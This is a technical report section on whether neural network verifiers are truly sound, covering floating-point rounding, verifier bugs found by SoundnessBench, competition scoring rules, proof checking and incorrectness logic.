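|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, outward rounding | 0.5 to 1 | yes | no |
| 32-bit, outward rounding, cancels 2²⁴ first | 0.5 to 1 | yes | no |
| 32-bit, outward rounding, program's order | 0 to 2 | yes | yes |
| 32-bit, ordinary rounding, program's order | 0 to 0 | no | yes |

Szász and colleagues call the properties in the two right-hand columns theoretical soundness and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the real-number network, even though the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output the deployed network produces, in an environment that may vary from run to run. They prove that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness for interval analysis and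 its variants, the methods verifiers use to achieve theoretical soundness. The first two rows of the table show examples, one caused by the number format and the other by the order of operations. The last row shows that practical soundness doesn't imply theoretical soundness either.

Tighter methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN are no safer. They substitute back to the inputs, so in this example they would cancel the two large constants and find that y = x. The cancellation makes their bounds tight for the real-number network, but it also removes the step where the program makes its error.

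Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier configurations on 100 MNIST images, using networks designed to be sensitive to the number format or to the order of additions. No configuration was sound across both kinds of test. Changing the number format alone reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. These results refute any general claim that the verifiers are practically sound, but they can't show how often an ordinary network would be affected.

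Two earlier papers had exploited rounding against complete verifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed test images until a verifier could only just prove robustness, then found nearby images that the running network classified differently. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that rounding can make a verifier miscalculate a network's robustness.

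### Fixing the order or the number format

The third row of the table suggests a remedy, which is to have the verifier perform the same operations as the program, in the same order and number format. Its intervals then cover the program's output, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the rounded result of each step stays between the rounded bounds. The guarantee no longer holds if someone moves the network to another processor or installs a library that adds in a different order. The remedy also limits the verifier to plain interval analysis, which gives loose bounds, and rules out the faster centre-and-half-width formula, which performs different operations.

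Fixed-point arithmetic deals with the order in another way. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines a fixed-point format with b bits, f of them for the fraction, as the numbers

n/2ᶠ, where n is a whole number and −2ᵇ⁻¹ ≤ n < 2ᵇ⁻¹,

together with a rule for rounding and a rule for overflow. With b = 8 and f = 4, the format covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The steps are the same size everywhere, so adding two such numbers is exact unless the result leaves the range. Products still need rounding, but each one rounds the same way wherever it comes in the sum.

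Overflow can make the result depend on the order of operations again. With 8-bit integers capped at 127, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27, while 100 − 100 + 100 gives 100. The designer has to rule out overflow or use a format that wraps around from the top of the range to the bottom, so that the errors cancel.

Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, called quantised networks, to eliminate floating-point problems. But a quantised network is a different function from the trained one, so it needs its own proof. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) cites findings that verdicts on quantised networks can differ greatly from those on their real-number and floating-point counterparts.

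The proof is also harder to obtain. A real-number ReLU can be split into two linear pieces, but rounding turns the sloping piece into a staircase with many steps. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) concludes that methods designed for real-number ReLUs can't handle this staircase efficiently. Existing tools instead translated every bit of the calculation into a logical formula, which worked only for small networks. In *QNNVerifier* (2021), Song, Manino and colleagues report that they made such a translation faster by orders of magnitude, partly by using interval analysis to narrow the possible values and partly by replacing curved functions with discrete approximations.

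### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers for ordinary C code already reason about rounded arithmetic, so in principle they can prove a property of the deployed network directly, as long as the network runs that same code. Manino and colleagues give a simple case in which rounding matters. The SoftSign function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. At x = 15 it returns 0.9375, and at the slightly larger input 15.00000286 it returns 0.93749994.

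Researchers assembled 912 properties of C code that ranged from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes of processor time to check each property. For many of the small cases, they established the right answer by trying every possible 32-bit input. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the properties, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no conclusive verdict on the rest.

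| Tool | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | False "holds" | False "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

CBMC never passed a property that was violated, but more than a quarter of its "violated" verdicts were false. Ten of PeSCo's 34 passes were missed violations. ESBMC made no errors, but the people who ran the study also help to develop it. They used the published 2024 version without changes. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2025 version gave 231 correct and 10 incorrect verdicts, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none incorrect.

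Network size is the main obstacle. In one group of 108 properties, ESBMC decided 16, ten of them on networks with four neurons per layer. In another group of 296, from control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, CBMC decided 80 correctly and no other tool decided any. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

Even the C code doesn't fully specify the computation, because the language doesn't fix how standard library functions such as tanh round their results. Supplying explicit code for those functions reduced false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka, but it also gave the tools more code to analyse and brought little overall improvement.

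### Adding an allowance for rounding

A verifier can also keep its proof about the real-number network and separately bound how far the deployed network can depart from it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does this for a method that needs very little computation. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change. If the top class leads another class by a margin m at an image x, and this margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, then the lead survives everywhere within distance ε whenever

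m > L·ε.

The running program has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump. In the 32-bit program for (2²⁴ + x) − 2²⁴, the output is 0 at x = 1 and 2 at the next representable number, about 0.0000001 higher. Murray therefore applies the constant only to the real-number network and crosses between the two networks twice:

1. The program's margin at x differs from the real margin at x by at most E₁.
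2. The real margin falls by at most L·ε between x and any image x′ within distance ε.
3. The program's margin at x′ differs from the real margin at x′ by at most E₂.

The prediction is safe if m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ is positive, where m is now the margin the program reports. With m = 1 and L·ε = 0.9, for example, the proof succeeds only if the error bounds E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.1.

The method finds E₁ and E₂ by bounding the error layer by layer. The error after each layer is at most a multiple of the error before it, plus the rounding error the layer adds. For a sum of n products, the added error is at most about n·u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. This bound holds for any order of addition. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, n·u is about 0.0002. In the 16-bit format, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n·u is 1.5, which makes the bound useless.

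The theory assumes standard rounding, fully connected layers, and activation functions that add no rounding, such as ReLU. The certifier also checks that no value can overflow. Murray proved the theorems in Rocq, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but the program that applies them is written in Python and has no machine-checked proof.

The six test networks were trained to keep L small and had up to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons. The table gives their certified accuracy, where ε is a straight-line distance rather than a limit on each pixel. In the last column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network replace some worst-case assumptions.

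| Network | ε | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst case | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS (physics data) | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

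Allowing for rounding error lowers the CIFAR-10 network's score by 19 points but the 62-class EMNIST network's by less than one, although the two share an architecture. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images have large vectors compared with the small ε. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance doesn't lower any network's score, while in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no images.

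Each check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that can allow for rounding. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% in real arithmetic to 3.00% in 32-bit, even with a setting that undercounts the rounding. GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product inside its analysis, and these allowances accumulate through the layers. Murray's method is therefore the most practical of the remedies for networks of this kind, but it doesn't yet cover the specialised routines that many graphics processors use. The tests also had to avoid TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, because its 32-bit code replaces the smallest numbers with zero.

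### When a counterexample counts

Rounding creates a similar problem for "violated" verdicts. A verifier may find an input at which it computes h(x) ≤ 0, while another program computes a slightly positive value there. Earlier editions of the annual verification competition allowed for this by accepting small violations of the constraints, including those on the input.

Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rule for 2026 because a tolerance on the input enlarges the region C, which can make a true property false. For example, the property "y > 0 for every x between 0.00005 and 1" holds for the network y = x. If a judge lets x fall outside the range by 0.0001, then x = −0.00005 counts as an input, and the property fails. One tool could prove the property on the original region while another refuted it on the enlarged region, and the judge would have to call both correct.

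The competition now requires the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and compare the output with the property:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the tool earns full points, and the counterexample refutes any other tool's "holds".
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof.

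The second case protects a tool whose genuine counterexample fails in the reference program because of rounding. It also allows some false counterexamples to score. In the example, a tool could submit x = 0.00005, which is inside the allowed range and gives y = 0.00005. That is close enough to zero to earn full points, although the property holds. Two tools can therefore still both score with contradictory verdicts, but the tool with the correct verdict is no longer penalized because of the false one.

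Most tools prove properties of the real-number network, while the reference program uses floating-point arithmetic. A tool with a correct proof could in principle lose 150 points because the reference program rounds the wrong way at one input. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing which software is used makes such borderline results reproducible but that the results still depend on that software.

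### Networks nobody built to exploit rounding

Murray also measured how often rounding breaks proofs for ordinary networks. He started with an existing certifier that uses Lipschitz constants and calculates in exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the deployed network. For the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a search near the boundaries between classes found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no image that the program classified differently.

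Murray then altered the networks so that very large values inside them cancelled, as in the sum with 2²⁴. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier's assessment of the networks barely changed. The attack now refuted 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25%), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). These counts are lower bounds. Murray's own method certified no images for the altered networks.

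A smaller piece of evidence comes from Manino and colleagues, who translated two sets of competition networks into C. They reproduced a counterexample for all but two of 208 properties that real-number verifiers had refuted. They had no comparable way to check the properties that the verifiers had proved.

Rounding is unlikely to overturn a proof with a comfortable margin if the network was trained in the usual way. The risk is greater with a complete verifier, which can return "holds" when the minimum of h is barely above zero. An engineer can reduce this risk by asking for a proof that h(x) > δ, with δ larger than any plausible rounding error, but this is a guarantee only if someone proves that δ is large enough. A buyer can't assume that rounding errors are small in a network from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier may have chosen the weights to make them large.

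Shorter number formats also produce false certificates for ordinary networks at larger distances. When Murray ran the three unaltered networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at distances of about 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. Those distances are still well below the standard ones, but some hardware is now optimised for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which round even more coarsely.

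## Errors in the verifiers and how they are found

A soundness theorem covers a verifier's algorithm, but not the program that implements it and produces the verdict. That program reads the network file, calculates bounds, tracks cases and calls external libraries. A mistake in any of these steps can make the verdict false, even when rounding errors do not affect it.

A false "violated" verdict is easy to expose because the verifier has to supply a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "holds" verdict comes with no comparable evidence, so the direct way to refute a false one is to find a counterexample that the verifier missed. This is hardest when attacks fail, which is also when people most need a verifier.

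### A benchmark on which nobody could be wrong

This problem arose in the 2023 verification competition. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use attention. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team chose its 200 properties by removing every image for which an attack with 1,000 random starts found a counterexample, and every image that a simple linear-bound method could prove robust. This left properties that were hard to decide either way.

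Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex, reported that all the properties held. No other tool could refute any of them, so Marabou's verdicts were accepted under the competition's rules. Zhou and colleagues report that the verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

The same benchmark was still in use in 2026, when a different tool, ACT, reported that all 200 properties held. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's verdicts is wrong, and it may simply have a better method for transformers. But the benchmark can't establish whether ACT's verdicts are correct, and according to its description, it may not reveal soundness errors.

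### Training networks to hide a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on properties that are known to be false but hard to refute. They trained 26 small networks on random data with two classes and inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Each network has ten examples with a planted counterexample and ten without one, so a developer can't assume that every property is false.

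To plant a counterexample, they move every number in an example up or down by between 98% and 100% of the permitted distance ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. The new point x′ therefore lies very close to a corner of the box. Training then pursues two goals that conflict:

1. The network should choose the wrong class at x′. The loss for this goal is max(0, s − t + 0.01), where s is the score of the correct class and t the score of the wrong one. It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
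2. The network should choose the correct class everywhere else in the box. At each round, an attack searches the box for errors, and training corrects the errors it finds.

Keeping the lead small in the first goal makes x′ hard to find. In experiments on one architecture, an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted points stayed hidden with an ordinary loss, which keeps increasing the lead. Limiting the lead raised the average to between 5.8 and 10. For the second goal, Zhou and colleagues trained on the 300 most recent attack inputs for each example, because correcting the latest errors tended to bring back older ones. When they used only the newest input, no planted point stayed hidden.

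After training, they attacked every box again with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and added AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. On two networks where they measured it, the average distance from a counterexample to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026 and 0.00073. The intended lead of 0.01 is still 100 times the tolerance the competition allows for rounding, so rounding is unlikely to explain a false proof on these networks.

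### The false proofs

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers, some in more than one version or setting, for up to 100 seconds per property. A "holds" verdict on any of the 206 properties is an error.

| Verifier | False proofs | Properties it could attempt |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
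| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

Marabou made 29 errors. It was wrong on 19 of the 20 properties of vision transformers, and the other ten errors were on a network that uses tanh. Marabou's developers suspect that its connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine causes the errors, but the exact cause is unknown. The 2024 version made no errors, but it doesn't support the transformers.

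The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all involve networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of numbers with their average. The distance the window moves each time is called the stride. Both tools calculated their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which always treated the stride as equal to the window's width. When the two differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning.

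A verifier that misreads the stride of an average-pooling layer can give a valid proof about a different network. Suppose the layer's input is 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0 and its window has width 3. With a stride of 3, the windows don't overlap and both averages are 2. With a stride of 1, the averages are 2, 4, 4 and 2. If the network uses a stride of 1 but the verifier reads it as 3, the verifier can prove that no average exceeds 3 for this input, even though two of them do.

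Competition organisers and users commonly check one verifier against another. Here two well-known tools agreed on false verdicts because they ran the same code from the shared library, so their agreement provided little more evidence than one tool's verdict. Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix. SuperSimple, the minimal entry in the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, and several other entries rely on Gurobi.

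### How large an error the benchmark can detect

PyRAT's lack of errors is limited evidence that it is sound, because a verifier that always returned "unknown" would also make no errors. On the ordinary examples, PyRAT proved 34 of the 240 properties it could attempt, and none on the pooling or tanh networks. Its code for those layers might contain an error that never produced a wrong result because the bounds were too loose to prove anything.

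Zhou and colleagues tested the benchmark's sensitivity by adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. The first bug shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network by a chosen fraction. On four convolutional networks, no false proof appeared until the fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network. The second bug discarded a random share of the cases after each split, and no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%.

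These thresholds are surprisingly high. Each planted counterexample lies at least 98% of the way to the edge of the box, so shrinking the region by just over 2% removes it. The verifiers still couldn't complete a proof for the smaller region in the time allowed because their bounds were too loose. A similar effect probably explains the high threshold for the second bug. If every split gives two cases and the program discards a share β of them, the number of open cases is multiplied by 2(1 − β) on average while none can be proved, so it grows whenever β is below 50%. A program that lost 10% of its cases would be badly unsound, but this test would probably not reveal it within 100 seconds.

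Easier properties would expose smaller bugs, but an ordinary attack would then probably find the counterexamples first. A better verifier also makes the test more sensitive, because it can complete more of the false proofs that a bug allows.

### Checking bounds instead of verdicts

ACT includes a check that can find errors in a verifier without a counterexample. It runs the network on sample inputs from the region and compares the values inside the network with the bounds the verifier calculated for them. A single value outside its bounds proves that the bounds are wrong, even if the property holds.

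In the earlier example with h₁ = ReLU(2x) and x between −1 and 1, the correct upper bound on h₁ is 2. If a bug reduced it to 1, every x above 0.5 would expose the mistake, so a random sample would catch it a quarter of the time. In the pooling example, the sequence 0, 0, 6, 6, 0, 0 gives an average of 4, which contradicts a bound of 3. The check is less useful for bounds that are only slightly too tight, because few inputs reach the extremes. It also can't detect that the verifier omitted a case, unless somebody checks that every sample belongs to at least one case.

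DelBugV, a debugging tool by Elsaleh and Katz (2023), can shrink a network that triggers a verifier error to a small one that still triggers it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the tool needs a known failure to start from.

### Networks whose answers are known

The SAT ReLU benchmark, a set of 100 competition networks built from 3-SAT formulas, includes both true and false properties with known answers, so a tester can recognise when a verifier wrongly accepts a false property or wrongly rejects a true one. In SoundnessBench, the answers are certain only for the properties with planted counterexamples.

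In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright all answered the 100 SAT ReLU questions correctly. PyRAT answered 89 and made no errors. CORA answered 99 and made one error, while SuperSimple answered 65 and made 14. The networks have only one hidden layer of ReLUs, so these questions don't test the verifiers' code for pooling, tanh or attention.

The organisers didn't use the known answers to judge these results, but say that they will explore doing so in future.

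The 2026 competition also included a new version of SoundnessBench, with two networks and 60 properties.

| Tool | Credited "holds" | Credited "violated" | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The best tools could now find most of these counterexamples. α,β-CROWN refuted 45 of the 60 false properties, while the tools in the original tests refuted few. The two sets of tests used different networks, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly, but Zhou and colleagues had expected that better attacks would require new networks. The new version contains only fully connected, convolutional and ReLU layers, so it couldn't have revealed the earlier errors in pooling, tanh or attention.

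### What the competition counts as incorrect

Ladner and colleagues list the incorrect results for the regular part of the 2026 competition. The list combines wrong verdicts with "violated" verdicts that lack a valid counterexample. The results for each benchmark show where the errors occurred.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
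| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN, a benchmark of image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's large total of incorrect results probably includes few false proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, says that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The results fit this explanation well. Agate received credit for 254 of its "holds" verdicts but for none of its "violated" verdicts. On safeNLP, where the best tools refuted 662 properties, Agate had 661 incorrect results.

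NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. Two other tools decided all 1,080 safeNLP properties and found that 418 hold and 662 are violated. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 of the 418, so at most 28 of its 86 errors concern properties that hold, and at least 58 concern properties that are violated. The totals don't show whether NeuralSAT declared that these violated properties hold, which would be a serious soundness error, or correctly called them violated but supplied bad counterexamples.

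It is also unclear whether ACT's seven errors on the distribution-shift benchmark are false proofs or invalid counterexamples. ACT received credit for all 64 properties that hold and for one of the eight that are violated, and its errors are on the other seven. False proofs would be a reason to doubt its perfect score on the transformers, but invalid counterexamples would not be evidence about its proofs. Running ACT on the transformers from the original SoundnessBench would test its proofs more directly.

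SuperSimple's 14 errors on SAT ReLU may also be invalid counterexamples. Every input in a valid counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1, and an attack that moves in small steps can easily stop just short of those values. Competition reports would be much more useful for judging soundness if they listed false "holds" verdicts separately from invalid counterexamples.

### When an unsound answer pays

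With 10 points for a correct verdict and a deduction of 150 for an incorrect one, guessing breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%, but only if somebody notices every wrong guess. Suppose a tool guesses "holds", the guess is false with probability p, and another tool finds a counterexample to a false guess with probability q. The average gain is

10 − 160·p·q.

A tool gains on average by guessing that a property holds if p·q is below 1/16, where q is the probability that the guess is false and p is the probability that other tools catch a false guess. If other tools catch half of the false guesses, a tool gains as long as fewer than 12.5% of its guesses are false. On a benchmark like the transformer one, where q is close to zero, a tool gains by declaring that every property holds.

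SobolBox earned points in the competition with an unsound method. It samples the network, searches for the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if the range it found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, and its author calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited 204 of them. Even if both of SobolBox's incorrect results were false proofs, the error rate would be about 1%, well below the break-even point. On the cGAN benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine "holds" verdicts, one more than any other tool. NNV and n2v can also use a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the scores don't separate its verdicts from proofs.

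The final ranking weakens the penalty further. Each benchmark contributes a tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's, with a negative total counted as zero. An error on the large safeNLP benchmark, where the best tool earned 10,800 points, lowers a tool's score by about 1.5 percentage points. On the cersyve benchmark, where the best tool earned 120, a single error reduced nnenum's score to zero. Once a tool's score on a benchmark is zero, further errors there don't lower it.

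The penalty still affected the top rankings. NeuralSAT finished fourth with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" instead of its 94 incorrect results, it would have gained about 140 points and finished third. On SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed, α,β-CROWN decided 59 of the 60 properties correctly, but its one error left it behind Vibecheck, which decided 53.

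### A verifier written by an AI model

Vibecheck came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which usually means people describe what they want and an AI model writes the code. It combines many of the field's known methods, including zonotopes, optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

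Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright don't appear in the list of incorrect results. This is strong evidence that Vibecheck's 1,161 "violated" verdicts are correct, because the organisers ran the network on each counterexample. Its 1,947 "holds" verdicts have had a much weaker test, because the competition can expose a false proof only where another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck itself found counterexamples for nearly all of those properties, and verifiers often attack a property before trying to prove it, so its proof code may never have run on them. The totals show at least 22 properties that another tool refuted and Vibecheck did not, and it made no false claim on any of them.

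Agreement with other tools adds some support for Vibecheck's "holds" verdicts. About two thirds of them are on 13 benchmarks where α,β-CROWN decided every property. The two programs appear to be separate, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between tools that share auto_LiRPA. But Vibecheck uses optimised linear bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN, so the same misunderstanding could still affect both.

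The result therefore shows that an AI model can write a verifier that competes with the best in speed and coverage. It is also moderate evidence that Vibecheck's proofs are correct on the kinds of network in the competition. It does not show that the code is free of errors, since α,β-CROWN was also successful before SoundnessBench revealed the pooling bug.

### Proofs that another program can check

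A verifier can also support a "holds" verdict with a proof that a second program checks. Zhou and colleagues cite Isac and colleagues (2022) on verifiers that produce such proofs. For a ReLU network, the proof can follow the tree of cases that branch and bound creates. The verifier has to show that each leaf (the end of a branch) contains no counterexample.

A verifier can use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to prove that a leaf contains no counterexample. It writes the conditions that a counterexample in the leaf would have to meet as linear inequalities of the form "something ≤ 0". If no values satisfy them all, there are non-negative numbers, called Farkas coefficients, by which the inequalities can be multiplied so that they add up to an impossible statement such as 0.4 ≤ 0. The verifier has to solve a linear program to find these coefficients, but anyone can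 check them with only multiplication and addition.

The earlier network y = 0.4 + h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(2x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), is a complete example. The property to prove is that y is positive, so a counterexample would have to satisfy 0.4 + h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0. The proof has two leaves, and every coefficient is 1.

| Leaf | Inequalities a counterexample must satisfy | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| h₂ off | 0.4 + h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0; −h₁ ≤ 0; h₂ ≤ 0 | 0.4 ≤ 0 |
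| h₂ on | 0.4 + h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0; 2x − h₁ ≤ 0; h₂ − x ≤ 0; −x ≤ 0 | 0.4 ≤ 0 |

The checker has three things to confirm:

1. The leaves cover every possibility. Here they do, because h₂ is either on or off.
2. Each inequality follows from the network, the input region, the negated property or the assumptions of that leaf.
3. The weighted sum is impossible.

If a leaf uses the triangle relaxation, the upper line depends on bounds on the neuron's input, so the proof must justify those bounds as well.

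This method can also remove the effect of rounding in the verifier. With 0.7 in place of 0.4, the triangle relaxation proves the property without any split. The coefficients are 3/4 for −h₁ ≤ 0, 1/4 for 2x − h₁ ≤ 0, and 1 for the rest, and the sum is the contradiction 0.2 ≤ 0. Suppose rounding changes the first two coefficients to 0.7499 and 0.2501. The terms in x no longer cancel, and the sum becomes 0.2 + 0.0002x ≤ 0. Since x is at least −1, the left-hand side is at least 0.1998, so the contradiction remains. A checker that uses exact arithmetic can therefore accept coefficients from a fast verifier that rounds, provided the rounding errors are too small to remove the contradiction.

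The main drawback of these proofs is their size, since they need coefficients for every leaf. Reluplex made about 1,240 splits per network to prove Property 3 of ACAS Xu, which would mean about 1,241 leaves. With 300 ReLUs and roughly three conditions for each, a leaf has about 900 inequalities. The whole proof could contain more than a million coefficients, or about 9 megabytes at eight bytes each. Many would be zero, so a format that omits zeros could shrink the proof, while exact fractions could make it larger. A checker doesn't have to search for good splits and coefficients, but it still has to visit every leaf. For a problem with billions of leaves, storing the proof may be impractical even if the verifier can finish.

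Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built an independent checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them. They expect such checkers to make it easier to use network verifiers' results in interactive theorem provers, which people use to build machine-checked proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite further work on proof production by Elboher and colleagues (2025) and by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, some of whom develop NeuralSAT. The competition organisers eventually want to require a proof for every "holds" verdict. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production works only with particular verifiers, so it can't test the many tools that produce no proofs. That is a good reason to keep benchmarks like SoundnessBench for now, but a competition rule requiring proofs could solve much of this problem.

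### What people still have to trust

With a proof checker, users don't have to trust the verifier's search, bounds or case splitting, because a bug in any of them would produce a proof that the checker rejects. They still have to trust the checker, which can be much smaller and simpler than the verifier, and the code that turns the network file and the property into inequalities.

That translation is a weak point. If the checker had relied on auto_LiRPA's reading of the pooling layer, it would have received the wrong inequalities and might have accepted a valid proof about the wrong network. A checker should therefore read the network file with its own code, preferably written by different people. Comparing the outputs of the verifier's and checker's versions of the network on random inputs takes little computation and catches many mistakes of this kind.

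The alternative is to prove the verifier's code correct once, so that individual verdicts need no separate proof. This suits simple methods better than large verifiers that change every year and call commercial solvers. The proof must also cover the program that people run. Murray's Python certifier, for example, still has no such proof, so a coding mistake could produce a false certificate.

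## Testing a network by searching for failures

Testing can refute a property of a network with one bad output, but good outputs establish the property only for the inputs tested. Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, wrote in 1976 that testing can be effective at showing the presence of bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

Testing can show that a region contains no counterexample if it tries every input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and Manino and colleagues tried all of them to settle some of their smallest cases. This soon becomes impossible as the number of input values grows. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to two brightness steps either way, it has five possible values, and the region contains 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A tester therefore has to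 choose which inputs to try. Random samples can support a statistical claim about the rest of the region, but they can't show that it contains no counterexample.

### A logic for proving that errors occur

Peter O'Hearn, then at Facebook and University College London, published incorrectness logic in 2020 to give bug-finding the kind of theory that proofs of correctness already had. The practical motive, according to Bruni and Gori's lecture slides *Program analysis* (2024), was that Facebook's developers made more than 100,000 code changes a week, so an analyser had to report errors within 15 minutes and raise as few false alarms as possible.

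The logic reverses an older one by Tony Hoare. Let post(c, P) be the set of all states that a program c can reach from starting states in P. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) gives both definitions:

- Hoare's triple {P} c {Q} means post(c, P) ⊆ Q, so Q contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones.
- O'Hearn's triple [P] c [Q] means Q ⊆ post(c, P), so every state in Q is reachable, but Q may leave some reachable states out.

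In Hoare's triple, Q is an over-approximation, like the covering sets that verifiers compute. In O'Hearn's, it is an under-approximation.

Bruni and Gori illustrate the difference with a program that starts with y = 0 and sets y to 42 if x is even. An incorrectness triple with the result "y = 42" is invalid, because that result includes the state x = 1, y = 42, which the program can't reach. With the result "y = 42 and x is even", the triple is valid. A Hoare triple with that same result is invalid, because an odd x leaves y at 0.

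The definitions also apply to a network. The two-unit network at the start of this report computes y = −|x₁ + x₂| for inputs between −2 and 2, so its outputs range from −4 to 0.

| Set of outputs Q | Hoare triple | Incorrectness triple |
|---|---|---|
| −8 to 0, from interval analysis | valid | invalid, since no input gives −8 |
| −4 to 0, the exact range | valid | valid |
| −4 only, from one test at x₁ = x₂ = 2 | invalid | valid |

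O'Hearn's "principle of denial" connects the two logics. If Q contains only reachable states and one of them violates a property, no valid Hoare triple can establish that property. The single test in the last row therefore refutes "y is always greater than −3.9".

The two logics also allow opposite simplifications. A proof of correctness may enlarge Q and drop details along the way, but it has to cover every path through the program. To prove incorrectness, one may shrink Q and ignore most paths, as long as the proof keeps enough detail about the rest. For example, a tester can examine just one of the 2ⁿ on/off patterns in a network with n ReLUs, and any violation found there is real.

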